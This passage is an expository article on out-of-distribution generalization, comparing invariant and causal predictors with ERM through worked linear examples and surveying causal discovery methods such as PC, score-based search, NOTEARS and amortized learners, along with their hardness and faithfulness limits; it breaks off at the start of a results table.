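# Causal discovery and shortcut invariance in out-of-distribution learning: what each can guarantee and at what cost

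## What is out-of-distribution generalization, and why would knowing causes help?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means predicting well on data from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers call this change in distribution a distribution shift. A hospital may train a diagnostic model on its own scans and then share it with a second hospital with different scanners and patients. A bank may fit a credit model before a recession and keep using it during one. The standard guarantees of machine learning do not cover these cases, because they assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

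The usual way to train a predictor is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the training examples and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on them. The loss is a numerical penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared error, and the risk is its expected value. ERM uses every correlation that lowers the loss on the pooled data. This is sensible if new data resemble the training data, but it causes errors when some of those correlations were accidents of how people collected the training data.

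### Shortcuts and environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a thought experiment that has become the usual illustration. Most pictures of cows show them on green pasture, and most pictures of camels show them in the desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The background is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in training through a relation that can change at test time. Body shape is a core feature, whose relation to the label stays fixed under the shifts considered. Nothing in ERM favors the core feature. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) point out in *Shortcut Invariance* that the shortcut is often the better predictor during training, as with digit classifiers that rely on background color.

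Comparing data from different sources can reveal the problem before the model is deployed. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that the photographs come from two environments, which are labeled sources of data with their own distributions. Here, each environment is a country. In one country 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in the other 90% do. We also assume that camels stand on sand in the same proportions. A rule that uses only the background is then right 80% of the time in the first country, 90% in the second and 85% on an equal mixture. In a third country, where only 10% of the animals stand on the expected ground, it is right 10% of the time. The small gap between 80% and 90% is a warning that the link between animal and background varies with the source. Pooling and shuffling the photographs discards this information. A classifier that uses body shape could be an invariant predictor,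 one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered.

Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers use two stricter measures. Worst-case risk is the highest expected loss over a stated set of possible test distributions. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut value where the model does worst. The photographs form four groups (cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, camels on sand). The background rule is 85% accurate overall, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it mislabels every cow on sand.

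### Causal models and interventions

The photographs show that only some relations last, and causal models give a general account of which ones will. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes, called its causal parents, and a noise term. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a causal graph, which must contain no cycles. An intervention changes the equation or the noise of one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, a farmer who leads cows onto a beach intervenes on the background but doesn't change the cows' shape.

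On this view, environments differ because of interventions. The main alternative is to consider all test distributions within a certain statistical distance of the training distribution. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) uses interventions partly because they can produce test data that is very far from the training data by any common measure of distance, yet good prediction may still be possible on that data.

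A small example makes the difference visible. Let

- X1 ~ N(0,1), a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1,
- Y = X1 + e,
- X2 = sY + h,

where e and h are noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of each other and of X1. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2. The causal graph is a chain, X1 → Y → X2, so X1 is the only causal parent of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. The number s differs by environment, and every change of s is an intervention on X2. Arjovsky and colleagues use a chain of the same shape but vary the noise, and Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, vary the coefficient, as here.

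Take the best linear predictor aX1 + bX2 in an environment with a given s. Its error must be uncorrelated with both inputs. The variances are 1 for X1, 2 for Y and 2s² + 1 for X2, and the covariances are 1 between X1 and Y, s between X1 and X2, and 2s between X2 and Y. This gives two equations:

a + sb = 1
sa + (2s² + 1)b = 2s

Substituting a = 1 − sb into the second equation gives (1 + s²)b = s, so the weights are a = 1/(1 + s²) and b = s/(1 + s²). The effect X2 receives weight because it contains information about the noise e that X1 lacks.

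Suppose all the training data have s = 1. Both weights are then 1/2, and the prediction error is Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = (e − h)/2, with variance 0.5. If the same predictor is tested where s = −1, its error becomes X1 + 1.5e − 0.5h, with variance 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. Since Y itself has variance 2, a constant guess of zero would have done better. The predictor that uses X1 alone has error e, with variance 1, in both environments. Its expected squared error is therefore 0.5 higher than the first predictor's in training, but 2.5 lower when s = −1.

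### Why the relation to the causes survives

The constant error of X1 follows from a general property of structural causal models. In these models, Y is a function of its causal parents and its noise. An intervention on another variable can change how often each value of the parents occurs, but it changes neither this function nor the distribution of the noise. The distribution of Y given its parents is therefore the same in every environment that such interventions create. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give a short proof for linear models that also covers interventions that rearrange the causal graph among the other variables. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Economists call it autonomy, and researchers who work on causal graphs call it modularity.

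The argument needs two conditions.

The mechanism that generates Y must not change. If the test environment had Y = 2X1 + e, the predictor X1 would have error X1 + e, whose variance is 2 instead of the earlier 1. Arjovsky and colleagues relax this condition slightly by letting the variance of Y's noise vary within a finite range, because that changes the size of the errors but not the best prediction rule.

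There must also be no hidden common cause of Y and its parents. Suppose an unobserved variable H affects both Y and its parent X1, with X1 = H + u and Y = X1 + H + e, where H, u and e are independent with variance 1. Regressing Y on X1 gives a slope of 1.5, because a high X1 tends to occur with a high H. If an experimenter sets X1 at random, X1 is no longer correlated with H and the slope drops to 1, although the equation for Y has not changed. Christiansen and colleagues note more generally that intervening on the inputs preserves the distribution of Y given both the inputs and the hidden variable, but may change the distribution given the inputs alone. Predicting with the causal slope of 1 gives the same error in both situations (H + e, with variance 2), but ordinary regression on the training data does not find that slope.

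Data from several training environments can show that a relation has been stable so far, but not that it will hold in the test environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that it will, and think nothing useful can be said without that assumption. To prove that training data can be insufficient, Christiansen and colleagues construct linear models that all produce the same training distribution and differ only in a hidden variable. Once an intervention lets that hidden variable drive X, no single predictor comes close to the lowest achievable worst-case error in every model, even if the training data reveal the causal slope.

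Features other than causal parents can also have a stable relation to the label. Many prediction tasks are anticausal, meaning that the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. An effect whose own equation never changes is a good core feature. If s always stayed at 1, discarding X2 would double the error from 0.5 to 1 for no benefit. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model in which the label comes first and generates all the features, some in the same way everywhere and some in a way that varies. They reasonably avoid the popular word "spurious" for the second kind, because a correlation between a cause and its effect is real even when its strength varies.

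### Best in the worst case, often not otherwise

Stability is not the same as accuracy, and a predictor can be stable and useless. The constant guess of zero has error 2 for every value of s. The stronger claim for the causal predictor is that it has the lowest worst-case risk, and the example allows a direct check. For any predictor aX1 + bX2, the squared error in an environment with coefficient s is

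(1 − a − bs)² + (1 − bs)² + b².

Unless b = 0, this grows without limit as s grows. When b = 0, it equals (1 − a)² + 1, which is smallest at a = 1. So when s can take any value, X1 alone is the best linear predictor in the worst case.

The causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error even without extreme values of s, as long as one possible environment makes X2 independent of Y. At s = 0, where X2 is pure noise, the error is (1 − a)² + 1 + b², which is at least 1 for every choice of weights and equals 1 only for the causal predictor. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that the causal function attains the lowest worst-case risk whenever the set of possible interventions includes one that makes the inputs independent of the unobserved influences on Y. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues reach a similar result without requiring the features to be causes. For any set of features whose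 relation to Y is invariant, the best predictor from that set is optimal in the worst case over (roughly) all test distributions that preserve the relation. Arjovsky and colleagues go further and state that, over all interventions that respect Y's mechanism, three properties coincide: invariance, the exclusive use of causal parents, and the lowest worst-case risk.

All of this depends on how much the test distributions can vary. The ERM predictor trained at s = 1 has squared error (s² − 3s + 3)/2 at a test value s, which gives the following comparison.

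| Test value of s | ERM predictor from s = 1 | X1 alone | Best linear predictor for that s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

At s = 2, the coefficient is twice its training value, and the ERM predictor has half the error of the causal one. Its error is lower than the causal predictor's for every s between about 0.38 and 2.62. If s were known to lie between 0.5 and 2, the ERM predictor's highest error would be 0.875, and the causal predictor would not be the best choice even for minimizing worst-case error.

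The same is true of the photographs. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, imagine that 95% of the animals stand on the expected ground in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor ignores the background because the background's link to the label varies. This is right for a test environment where the figure is 0%, but it may waste information wherever the figure is above 50%. For this reason, *Anchor regression* (2018) treats robust prediction and the recovery of causal effects as goals that can differ. The method of that name protects against shifts up to a chosen strength, which places it between ordinary regression and a fully causal answer.

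Using the shortcut relies on an assumption about the range of future shifts. Christiansen and colleagues show that if the real interventions fall inside an assumed set, the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over that set does no worse in the worst case than the causal function. If they fall outside the set, it can do worse. For example, a predictor chosen for s between 0.5 and 2 has a risk of 3.5 when s = −1.

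If worst cases are rare, average error may matter more, and which predictor has the lower average error depends on how much the environments vary. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show that if the coefficients are random with mean zero, a predictor fitted to the pooled data never beats the invariant one on average over new environments. If the mean is not zero, this holds only when the variance is large enough. In the running example, if future values of s have mean 1 and variance V, the ERM predictor from s = 1 has an average error of (1 + V)/2, which is lower than the causal predictor's only when V is below 1.

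### What one has to know

We knew from the example's equations that X1 is the cause of Y and X2 the effect, but in practice we would have to work this out. Causal discovery means inferring the causal graph, or part of it, from data. It can succeed only where the graph is identifiable, meaning that the observed distributions determine it uniquely, given unlimited data and the stated assumptions. Data from s = 1 alone do not identify the graph here, because the reversed chain X2 → Y → X1 fits the same normal distribution equally well. A second environment with s = −1 helps, because the slope of Y on X2 changes from 2/3 to −2/3 while the slope on X1 stays at 1. But the constant guess is also invariant, so invariance can exclude candidates without singling out the causes.

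Finding an invariant set of variables takes a few lines of algebra when there are two candidates. With 30, there are more than a billion subsets to test, and Gu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial invariant linear predictor is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm handles every case. Images add a different problem because the measured variables are pixels, which do not cause one another.

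Methods that need less computation avoid the search. Invariant risk minimization trains a network so that the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. Pal and colleagues add noise to the internal features that correlate most strongly with the label, hypothesizing that these are the shortcuts. Both methods run on neural networks, and neither needs a causal graph. What must one know or compute to obtain a predictor with the worst-case guarantee of X1, and how much of that guarantee can a method that needs less computation provide?

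## Why is it hard to recover a causal graph over many variables?

The predictor with the worst-case guarantee uses the causal parents of the label, so the direct way to obtain it is to recover the causal graph and read off the parents. This is hard with many variables for three reasons. Different graphs can produce exactly the same data, so even unlimited data may not determine the right one. The number of possible graphs grows too fast with the number of variables to check them all. The statistical tests that narrow the choice are unreliable on finite samples. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, still list "reliable and scalable causal discovery" among a dozen open challenges in causal inference.

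### Graphs that observational data cannot tell apart

Observational data are collected without intervening in the system. Most of what we can learn from them about the graph comes from conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Smoking makes a cloudy chest X-ray more likely, but once we know whether the patient has lung cancer, learning whether they smoke does not change the probability of a cloudy X-ray.

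Three small graphs show what such facts can reveal:

- In X → Y → Z, X and Z are dependent, but they are independent given Y.
- In X ← Y ← Z, the same two statements hold.
- In X → Y ← Z, X and Z are independent, but they are dependent given Y.

In the last pattern, X → Y ← Z, Y is a collider, a variable at which two arrows on a path meet. Suppose X and Z are independent and Y = X + Z. We can infer nothing about Z from X alone, but if we also know that Y = 0, then Z must equal −X. Observational data can therefore distinguish the collider from the two chains, but conditional independence cannot distinguish the chains from each other or from the common cause X ← Y → Z.

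A rule called d-separation extends this to graphs of any size. A path is any sequence of connected variables, regardless of arrow direction. A set S of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendant in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are conditionally independent given S in every distribution the graph can generate.

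Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. Kitson and colleagues cite a 1990 theorem by Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl that makes this easy to check. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

Suppose the season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains, both of these wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The only v-structure is sprinkler → wet ← rain. It also determines the direction of the arrow from wet to slippery, since the reverse arrow would create a new v-structure. But the data don't determine the directions of the arrows between the season and the sprinkler or rain. They fit equally well if the sprinkler determines the season and the season determines the rain, and only outside knowledge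 rules this out. Someone can therefore learn a target's causal parents from observational data if the target is wet pavement, but not if it is the sprinkler, because the season might be the sprinkler's cause or its effect.

Dense graphs leave more arrow directions undetermined. If every pair of variables has an arrow between them, there are no v-structures, so every ordering of the variables gives an equivalent graph. With ten variables, that makes 10! = 3,628,800 graphs. Assumptions about the form of the equations can reduce this number, and so can data from several environments, as the change of slope did for the chain X1 → Y → X2. Hidden common causes make recovery harder still. Many methods assume that there are none, an assumption called causal sufficiency, which *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes as inevitably violated in the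 real world.

### Too many graphs to check

The number Gₙ of acyclic graphs on n variables follows a recurrence that Robinson published in 1973:

Gₙ = Σ (−1)^(i−1) · C(n, i) · 2^(i(n−i)) · Gₙ₋ᵢ, summed over i from 1 to n, with G₀ = 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i variables from n. For three variables it gives 36 − 12 + 1 = 25 graphs. For five it gives 29,281, and for ten about 4.2 × 10^18. A computer that checked a billion graphs per second would need more than 130 years for ten variables.

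A problem can have many candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. A list of 100 names has far more possible orderings than there are graphs over ten variables, but sorting it is quick because each comparison rules out many orderings at once. A conditional independence test can similarly rule out many graphs at once.

### The PC algorithm

The best-known method of this kind is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It assumes causal sufficiency, and it assumes that the data contain no conditional independences beyond those that the graph implies. It has six steps:

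1. Connect every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test every pair for independence, and delete the edge if the test finds it.
3. Test each pair that still has an edge for independence given one neighbor of either variable. If the test finds independence, delete the edge and record that neighbor as the pair's separating set.
4. Repeat with sets of two neighbors, then three, and so on, until no variable has enough neighbors left.
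5. Find every X – Y – Z in which X and Z have no edge between them. If their separating set does not contain Y, then Y is a collider, so point both edges at Y.
6. Orient any other edge for which one of the two directions would create a new v-structure or a cycle.

In the garden example, the algorithm starts with ten edges. We assume that no two variables are unconditionally independent, so step 2 deletes nothing. The sprinkler and the rain are independent given the season, and slipperiness is independent of each of the other three variables given wet pavement. These independences remove four edges. The season and wet pavement are independent given both the sprinkler and the rain, which removes a fifth edge and leaves the correct five. The separating set for the sprinkler and the rain contained only the season, so wet pavement must be a collider, and the edge between wet pavement and slipperiness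 must therefore point to slipperiness. The two edges at the season correctly stay undirected.

The number of tests depends mainly on the graph's maximum degree d, the largest number of neighbors that any variable has. If two variables are not neighbors in the true graph, the parents of one of them are enough to separate the pair, so the algorithm never needs to condition on more than d variables at once. *Structure Learning of Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2011) gives a worst-case bound for n variables of 2 · C(n, 2) · Σ C(n−1, i) tests, summed over i from 1 to d. For 100 variables, this is 49 million tests if d = 2, 1.6 billion if d = 3 and about 750 billion if d = 5. The bound is polynomial in n when d is fixed, growing roughly as n^(d+2), but becomes exponential when d can grow with n.

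Most runs need far fewer tests, because early deletions leave fewer neighbors to condition on. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, report that their implementation can handle sparse graphs with hundreds or thousands of variables, some of which may have as many as 30 neighbors. But many real networks contain hubs, which tend to have more neighbors as the network grows. According to *The Reduced PC-Algorithm* (2018), PC is slow and inaccurate on such networks.

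### Searching by score

Score-based methods score each graph and look for the one with the highest score. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which takes the log-likelihood of the data under the graph and subtracts a penalty of (m/2) log N, where m is the number of parameters and N is the number of data points. Without the penalty, a graph with every possible arrow would score at least as well as any simpler graph, because adding an arrow never makes the fit worse.

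Greedy search starts with no arrows. It scores every arrow that it could add without creating a cycle, adds the one that raises the score most, and repeats until no addition raises it. It then tries deletions in the same way. Each step compares at most about n² graphs, but the search can stop at a graph that no single change improves, even though a better graph exists. Greedy equivalence search moves between Markov equivalence classes, so it doesn't compare graphs that the data cannot distinguish. Newer methods replace the discrete steps with continuous optimization, often using neural networks.

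Kalisch and Bühlmann compared the PC algorithm with greedy equivalence search and with a score-based method that considers only trees. On their simulated data, the score-based methods recovered a large share of the true edges but also added many false ones, while 91% of the edges PC reported were correct. They preferred PC because they valued a reliable partial answer, which is reasonable when data are scarce.

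### NP-hard, with a sparse exception

These methods avoid checking every graph, but none is both fast and certain to find the best graph in every case. There is good reason to doubt that any method could be, because finding the best graph is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The theorem that establishes this for graphs is older than the NP-hardness result of Gu and colleagues on invariant predictors.

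*Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012) proves the older theorem, which was first published in the early 2000s. A Bayesian network is an acyclic graph with a probability table for each variable, and the table has a row for each combination of the parents' values. The problem is to decide, given the exact joint distribution of a set of variables with finitely many values, whether some acyclic graph over them can represent that distribution exactly with at most b parameters. Having the exact distribution is equivalent to having unlimited data, yet the problem is NP-hard. It remains so even with an independence oracle, which answers any question about conditional independence correctly in constant time, and even if each variable in the solution may have at most k parents, for every k of 3 or more.

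The proof translates a known NP-hard problem, finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle in a directed graph, into graph learning. Chickering and colleagues replace each arrow of that graph with a small group of variables, two of which, C and F, have a hidden common cause. No set of observed variables separates C from F, so a Bayesian network over the observed variables has to connect them. Connecting them in one direction takes 16 parameters and preserves the path along the original arrow, while the other direction takes 18 and interrupts it. The network with the fewest parameters uses the 16-parameter direction for as many pairs as possible without completing a cycle, so the arrows it interrupts are a smallest set whose removal breaks every cycle in the original graph.

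Claassen, Mooij and Heskes (2013) seem to prove the opposite in *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard*. They also assume an independence oracle and allow hidden variables. If there are n variables and none has more than k neighbors, their algorithm finds everything about the causal graph that can be learned from conditional independence in at most about n^(2(k+2)) tests.

Both theorems are correct and do not conflict, because they concern different outputs. A Bayesian network can contain only ordinary arrows between observed variables. The causal model of Claassen and colleagues can also contain a double-headed edge C ↔ F, which means that neither variable causes the other and that something hidden affects both. This edge removes the need to choose a direction between C and F or avoid a cycle, so the translation from the older problem no longer works. One paper limits each variable's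 parents and the other limits all its neighbors, but this does not explain the contrasting results, because every variable in the hardness construction has only a few neighbors.

The output with the double-headed edge is better for finding causes, because the smallest Bayesian network draws an arrow between C and F that is causally wrong in either direction. Chickering and colleagues also recognize an easy case of their problem. A polynomial number of tests is enough if the conditional independences exactly match some graph over the observed variables and we know a limit on the number of parents. They doubt that these conditions hold in most real applications.

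A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to run. With 100 variables and k = 3, n^(2(k+2)) is 10^20. Claassen and colleagues accept that the worst case is infeasible for large n, but they expect typical cases to be much faster and mention preliminary trials on random graphs of up to 200 variables.

### Effects that cancel

The positive results so far assume faithfulness, which means that an independence in the data corresponds to a missing connection in the graph. Formally, a distribution is faithful to a graph if its only conditional independences are those that d-separation implies. Constraint-based methods such as PC typically rely on this assumption, as do traditional score-based methods, according to *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*.

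Faithfulness fails when the effects along two paths cancel. Suppose exercise (X1) increases appetite (X2), appetite increases weight (X3), and exercise also reduces weight directly:

- X1 = e1,
- X2 = 0.8 X1 + e2,
- X3 = −0.4 X1 + 0.5 X2 + e3,

where the noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The covariance of exercise and weight is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the two are independent even though one causes the other. PC deletes the edge between them with an empty separating set. Since that set does not contain appetite, step 5 makes appetite a collider and draws an arrow from weight to appetite. Weight now appears to have no causes at all, when in fact it has two.

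Exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution, which is the usual defense of faithfulness. But a zero correlation cannot be distinguished from a very small one in a finite sample. If the direct effect is −0.35 instead of −0.4, the correlation between exercise and weight is about 0.045. With 500 people, a test at the 5% level misses this correlation about 83% of the time, and PC then makes the same mistake as before. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,900 people.

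*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) measures how common such near-cancellations are. The paper calls a normal distribution λ-strong-faithful if every correlation and partial correlation (the correlation that remains after adjusting for other variables) is larger than λ in absolute value, unless the graph forces it to be zero. For a fixed number of variables, the relevant λ is of the order of 1/√N, where N is the number of data points, or about 0.01 for 10,000 data points.

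One simulation used random graphs with ten variables, an average of two neighbors each, and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Nearly all of the resulting distributions failed the condition at λ = 0.1, about 90% failed at λ = 0.01, and about 70% failed even at λ = 0.001.

They also prove lower bounds for particular shapes of graph. If we ignore the direction of the arrows, a tree has no loops and a ring has one. The two-hub graph in the table connects each of eight variables to the same two hubs, which creates many loops. For ten variables, the formulas give these minimum shares of failing coefficient values:

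| Shape of graph | Fails at λ = 0.01 | Fails at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9% | 61% |
| Ring | 37% | 99% |
| Two hubs | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Loops matter because they create more than one path between two variables, which gives effects more ways to cancel. In a tree, a correlation is small only if some coefficient along the path is small. When Uhler and colleagues excluded small coefficients from the simulation, trees failed much less often, but the two-hub graphs hardly improved.

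These shares assume that coefficients are uniformly distributed, and there is no reason to think real ones are. The condition is also strict, since a single small correlation anywhere in the graph counts as a failure, even if PC would get most of the edges right. PC runs only some of the possible tests, so it doesn't need every correlation to be large. But when Uhler and colleagues applied the condition only to correlations between true neighbors, conditioning on sets of variables no larger than the maximum degree, the shares for random graphs fell only slightly.

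The result weakens the best-known guarantee for PC. Kalisch and Bühlmann prove that, for sparse graphs, PC recovers all the edges (without their directions) even if the number of variables grows as any fixed power of the sample size. Their proof assumes that the nonzero partial correlations do not shrink too quickly, a condition they call "rather minimal". Uhler and colleagues, including Bühlmann, later found that condition very restrictive. Even for trees of bounded degree, it requires the number of variables to grow more slowly than √(N/log N), where N is the sample size. For 10,000 data points, this expression is about 33. Penalized likelihood methods can do without strong faithfulness, but their theory needs a different condition on the size of the coefficients, and Uhler and colleagues consider how the two conditions compare an open problem.

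### Why no test works for every distribution

So far we have assumed normal variables, for which a zero partial correlation means conditional independence. Without an assumption of this kind, no test can be guaranteed both to keep false alarms rare and to detect dependence reliably. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves this for tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. If a test wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the independence holds, then it also detects any dependence at most 5% of the time, at every sample size, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

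The proof hides X in the later digits of Z. Take a distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z. Suppose one data point has Z = 0.5271 and X = 0.8346, and replace Z with 0.52718346. This changes Z by less than 0.0001, and hiding X further down the decimal expansion makes the change as small as we like. But the new Z determines X completely, so knowing X as well adds no information about Y. X and Y are therefore independent given the new Z, although the data look almost the same. A test that usually reports dependence in the original data will also usually report it, wrongly, in the altered data.

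Ordinary independence is easier to test than conditional independence. To test whether X and Y are independent, one can shuffle the values of Y many times and check whether the real data look unusual among the shuffled versions. To test whether they are independent given Z, one can shuffle Y within each value of Z, provided Z has only a few values. But if Z consists of ten yes-or-no variables, it has 1,024 possible combinations, and most samples have little data for each.

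The theorem shows that every useful test assumes something about the distribution. It does not show that tests fail in practice, since one variable is rarely encoded in the digits of another in real data. Shah and Peters propose a test with a fairly mild assumption. It uses regression to predict X and Y separately from Z, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. Under some further technical conditions, its false-alarm rate is correct in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/N. But the test misses some kinds of dependence. For example, if X is symmetric around zero and independent of Z, and Y = X², the errors are uncorrelated even though X determines Y.

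The problem remains even with data from several environments. Shah and Peters point out that invariant causal prediction also relies on conditional independence tests, because it checks whether the label is independent of the environment given a candidate set of variables.

### How one wrong test spreads

PC runs many tests and uses the result of each one in later steps. It keeps an edge only if every test of that edge detects dependence. If PC tests a true edge 50 times, each test detects the dependence 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, PC keeps the edge only about 60% of the time. PC never restores a deleted edge. Deleting a true edge also removes candidates for later separating sets, so PC may fail to delete false edges. Step 5 uses the recorded separating sets to choose directions, so a wrong set can reverse an arrow elsewhere in the graph.

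Claassen and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a hidden common cause can lead PC to keep an edge between two variables that have no direct connection. The only set that separates them may include a variable that is no longer a neighbor of either, so PC never tests that set. The extra edge can then lead to wrong causal conclusions when PC orients the edges.

In the garden example, one early mistake can leave PC unable to determine the direction of any edge. The sprinkler wets the pavement, but people run it mostly in the dry season, when there is less rain to wet the pavement, and these two associations can roughly cancel. If the first round of tests therefore finds the sprinkler independent of wet pavement, PC deletes the edge between them. The two would be clearly dependent given the season, but PC does not test the pair again. The remaining edges connect sprinkler, season,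 rain, wet pavement and slipperiness in a line, in that order. This line lacks the v-structure at wet pavement, which was the only information that determined any direction. Someone who wants to predict wet pavement from its causes can no longer tell whether rain or slipperiness is one of them, and would not consider the sprinkler.

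## How far has causal discovery been scaled, and does it reach images and text?

Causal discovery now runs on more than a thousand measured variables, and takes only minutes on simulated data that suit the method. Much of this work builds on a 2018 paper that replaced searching through separate graphs with continuous optimization, the technique that trains neural networks. The faster methods each give up some of the theory behind the older ones. Images and text pose a different problem, because their causes are not among the measured variables.

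### From discrete search to continuous optimization

*DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) introduced NOTEARS, which represents a graph over d variables as a d × d matrix W. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of the arrow from variable i to variable j, or zero if there is no arrow. In the basic version, each variable is a linear function of its parents plus noise, and the loss is the total squared error from predicting every variable from its parents. The weights can take any real value, so an optimizer can adjust them all at once by following the slope of the loss.

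Without a further condition, the optimizer would draw arrows in both directions between correlated variables. NOTEARS rules out all cycles with one equation:

tr(exp(W∘W)) = d

Here W∘W is W with every entry squared, so no entry is negative. If we call this matrix A, its exponential is I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, where I is the identity matrix. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The jth diagonal entry of A^k sums the products of squared weights along every route that leaves variable j, follows k arrows and returns to j. The identity matrix contributes d to the trace and any cycle adds something positive, so the trace equals d only if the graph has no cycles.

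For two variables joined by opposite arrows with weights a and b, the trace is 2cosh(ab), which equals 2 only if a or b is zero. At a = b = 0.5, it is about 2.063. NOTEARS penalizes the amount by which the trace exceeds d, raises the penalty until almost no excess remains, and then deletes the small weights.

The condition is exact, but the problem is still hard. The graphs with a = 1, b = 0 and with a = 0, b = 1 have no cycle, but the point halfway between them, a = b = 0.5, does. To reverse an arrow, the optimizer must pass through either a cycle or a graph without that arrow. Both can be worse than where it started, so it may stop at the wrong graph. *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (2019) notes that this approach replaces the difficulties of combinatorial optimization with those of non-convex optimization. *DAGs with No Fears* (2020) points out that the slope of the constraint is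 also zero at every acyclic graph, and that common versions of the regularity conditions used in optimization theory fail even after a reformulation. NOTEARS thus describes acyclic graphs exactly but has no guarantee of finding the best one, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

It is also slow on large graphs because every optimization step computes a matrix exponential, which takes on the order of d³ operations for d variables. Going from 100 variables to 1,000 multiplies the operations per step by about a thousand.

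### How simulated benchmarks gave away the answer

NOTEARS and its early successors did very well on simulated data, where researchers know the true graph. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) attributes some of these results to a pattern in the variances. In typical simulations, each variable is the contribution from its parents plus its own noise, so variances tend to grow along the causal order. In the chain X1 → Y → X2 with s = 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order without any causal reasoning.

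The least-squares loss rewards this pattern. With only X1 and Y, where Y = X1 + e, the loss for an arrow from X1 to Y is the variance of X1 plus the variance of the error in Y, or 1 + 1 = 2. An arrow from Y to X1 gives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the correct direction has the lower loss. Recording X1 in a unit ten times smaller multiplies its values by ten. The losses then become 100 + 1 = 101 for the correct direction and 2 + 50 = 52 for the wrong one, so the change of unit reverses the arrow. Standardizing both variables to variance 1 gives both directions a loss of 1.5, so the loss no longer favors either.

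This agrees with the theory. Directions in a linear model with normal noise are identifiable if all the noise variables have the same variance, as X1 and e do here. Real measurements come in arbitrary units, so there is rarely a reason to assume equal variances.

Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the agreement between the order of increasing variance and the causal order. On commonly used simulated data, a simple baseline that exploits this order matched the performance of some continuous methods. On standardized data, those methods recovered neither the true graph nor its Markov equivalence class. The simulations that produce rising variances also leave a pattern in the covariances, which a method may still be able to exploit after standardization. Cinelli and colleagues reasonably list benchmarks and validation as an open challenge separate from scalable discovery.

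### Training a network to infer graphs

NOTEARS solves a new optimization problem for every dataset. An alternative is to train a neural network once, on many simulated datasets with known graphs, and then apply it to new data in a single pass. Researchers call this amortized causal discovery because the computation used for training is spread over all later uses.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CauScale*, trained such a network on random graphs with 10 to 500 variables. They simulated each dataset with either linear equations or small random neural networks, and included both ordinary observations and experiments that randomized one variable at a time. CauScale takes the data and the inverse of their covariance matrix as input. For every pair of variables, it returns the probabilities of an arrow in one direction, an arrow in the other, and no arrow. To save time, it averages its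 internal representations of neighboring data points so that later layers process fewer of them. Training took about 40 hours on eight GPUs.

Peng and colleagues measure accuracy by mean average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve over all possible arrows, where 100% is perfect. They tested the network on the two kinds of equations used in training and on two new kinds. The 1,000-variable graphs were also twice as large as any in training.

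| Equations in the test data | 100 variables, with experiments | 100 variables, observations only | 1,000 variables, with experiments | 1,000 variables, observations only |
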